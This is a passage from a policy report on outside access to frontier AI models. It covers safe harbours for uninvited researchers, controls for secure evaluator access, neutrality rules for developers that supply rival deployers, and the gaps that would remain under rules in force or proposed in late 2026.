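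A licence condition could keep exclusive contracts from making a shortage worse by letting a developer restrict only the people who saw its secrets rather than their whole firm.

### Safe harbours for uninvited researchers

Researchers working without a developer's invitation need a different kind of protection. Supporters of a safe harbour distinguish two kinds, legal and technical. Under a legal safe harbour, the developer promises not to sue researchers over good-faith testing, and under a technical one, it promises not to suspend their accounts for it. Researchers need both because automatic filters can also stop a test.

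Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) reviewed the policies of seven leading developers and found that none offered outside researchers comprehensive protection. In 2023 several leading companies promised the White House that they would encourage outsiders to find and report flaws, but their terms of service still prohibited much of the testing this requires. People who look for security holes in ordinary software are better protected, by company promises, accepted rules for reporting flaws and a US Department of Justice policy.

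The EU Code of Practice includes a safe harbour of both kinds for evaluators who are given access by a developer after a model's release. The developer may not retaliate against them for testing or publishing if they follow its procedure for reporting vulnerabilities and do not misuse user data, deliberately disrupt the service or endanger public safety. Brundage and colleagues also want safe harbours, but only for researchers who follow good practice, so that nobody can escape responsibility for real harm by calling it research.

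A safe harbour leaves much to the developer's goodwill. If it is only a company policy, the company decides what counts as good faith and can change the policy later. Even a safe harbour written into law would protect people who already have access without giving them more. A researcher could attack the public version of a model without fear of a ban, but still wouldn't get model internals, a version without safeguards or free credits.

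If it covered companies as well as academics, it would also help a rival deployer audit its own product. The developer might dispute the competitor's good faith, though, especially if the tests produced thousands of answers that the competitor could also use to train a model.

### Letting evaluators in without losing secrets

Developers often give security as a reason for limiting evaluators. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, consulted 39 experts, some of them from frontier developers, to work out how to reduce the danger. They identify seven risks:

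- theft of the model
- reconstruction of its abilities by an outsider
- tampering with the model
- ways around its safeguards
- accidental leaks
- stolen passwords or keys
- access that continues when it should have ended

They rate these risks separately for six kinds of access, from sending queries to seeing training data or model internals, and match each with technical, procedural or contractual controls. The developer is responsible for some controls, the evaluator for others, and both for the rest.

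Matching safeguards to each type of access is more useful than arguing about whether access in general is safe. An evaluator who can only send queries can't copy the weights but might collect enough answers to imitate the model, so it makes sense to limit the number of queries. An evaluator who studies the model's activations may need few queries but should probably work on the developer's premises, with an account that expires when the evaluation ends.

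Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI could summarise information too sensitive for an auditor to see directly. The AI agents that read transcripts for METR often made mistakes, so an auditor would need to check a sample of the summaries against the originals.

Hurel and colleagues argue that the lack of shared standards leads developers to restrict access and leaves evaluators without the information they need. Google supported their project, so the project's risk ratings deserve scrutiny, but the support also suggests that at least one developer wants a workable standard. Their framework explains how to grant access safely but lets the developer decide whether to grant it. Adding a legal duty to grant access would make it much harder for developers to refuse all requests by citing "security", because they would have to say which risk remained after the matching controls were applied.

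### What the rules could cost

A neutrality rule might reduce investment in new models, because developers would earn less from products built on them. The possible loss is large because businesses now spend so much on the developers' own coding agents. But the rule would not cap prices. A developer could still sell its own coding tool, and it could charge whatever customers would pay for its model as long as it charged similar customers the same. It would lose only the extra profit from keeping rivals off the model or slowing them down. The television study by Crawford and colleagues, whose results favoured a duty to supply, can't resolve this question because it left out investment.

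A developer could also avoid the rule by using its best model only in its own products. A rival might call this discrimination in version availability under the sample statute, and the developer would answer that it had never offered the model to any customer. Legislators would have to decide who is right, and if they sided with the developer, the rule would reward it for closing its API.

The risk of distillation is a reason to write a neutrality rule carefully, more than a reason to reject neutrality. A developer could apply the same ban on storing answers, and the same checks, to every customer that trains competing models. OpenAI would then have had to show why those terms were not enough before it refused Cursor access.

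The most serious danger is that a developer would have to supply a deployer it considers unsafe. The sample statute's exceptions cover security incidents, fraud, crime, foreign adversaries and companies on official lists. They do not clearly cover a merely careless deployer, such as one that sells a companion chatbot to teenagers without safeguards. The developer would have to argue that refusing such a customer is reasonable, and might keep supplying it for fear of losing in court.

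A law could reduce this danger by letting a developer suspend a customer immediately for a specific safety reason and requiring a quick independent review afterwards. The safety conditions should be public and apply to the developer's own products too. A careless deployer would lose access within hours, while a blameless rival could regain it in days instead of months. The reviewer would sometimes have to rely on confidential evidence, as happens in other fields, though this is uncomfortable for the deployer.

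Equal safety conditions would not be fair, however, if only the developer could meet them. Suppose a developer requires every coding tool to pass a deep audit, but gives the access needed for that audit only to its own team. It could then refuse its rivals under a rule that looks neutral. A neutrality rule with a safety exception therefore needs a guarantee of audit access. Neither Ramzanali and Rajan's statute nor the FRONTIER Act would give deployers that guarantee.

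### The four refusals under these rules

| Refusal | Rules in force in late 2026 | Rules still to come or only proposed | Gap that would remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model refused to a rival deployer | None specific to AI | Neutrality rule | Treatment of distillation and careless deployers; hidden price squeezes; models kept for the developer's own use |
| Audit access refused to a rival deployer | EU right to documentation and to complain | EU duty to agree on technical access for high-risk uses | Deep testing of all other products, including coding tools |
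| Access refused to an independent evaluator | The Commission's power to evaluate; Code of Practice for companies that signed it | Illinois audits from 2028; FRONTIER Act; the accord's voluntary audits | Evaluators that the developer did not choose and no regulator appointed |
| Evaluators' time reserved | None | Yearly report to Congress on the supply of verifiers | Exclusive contracts stay legal unless competition law forbids them |
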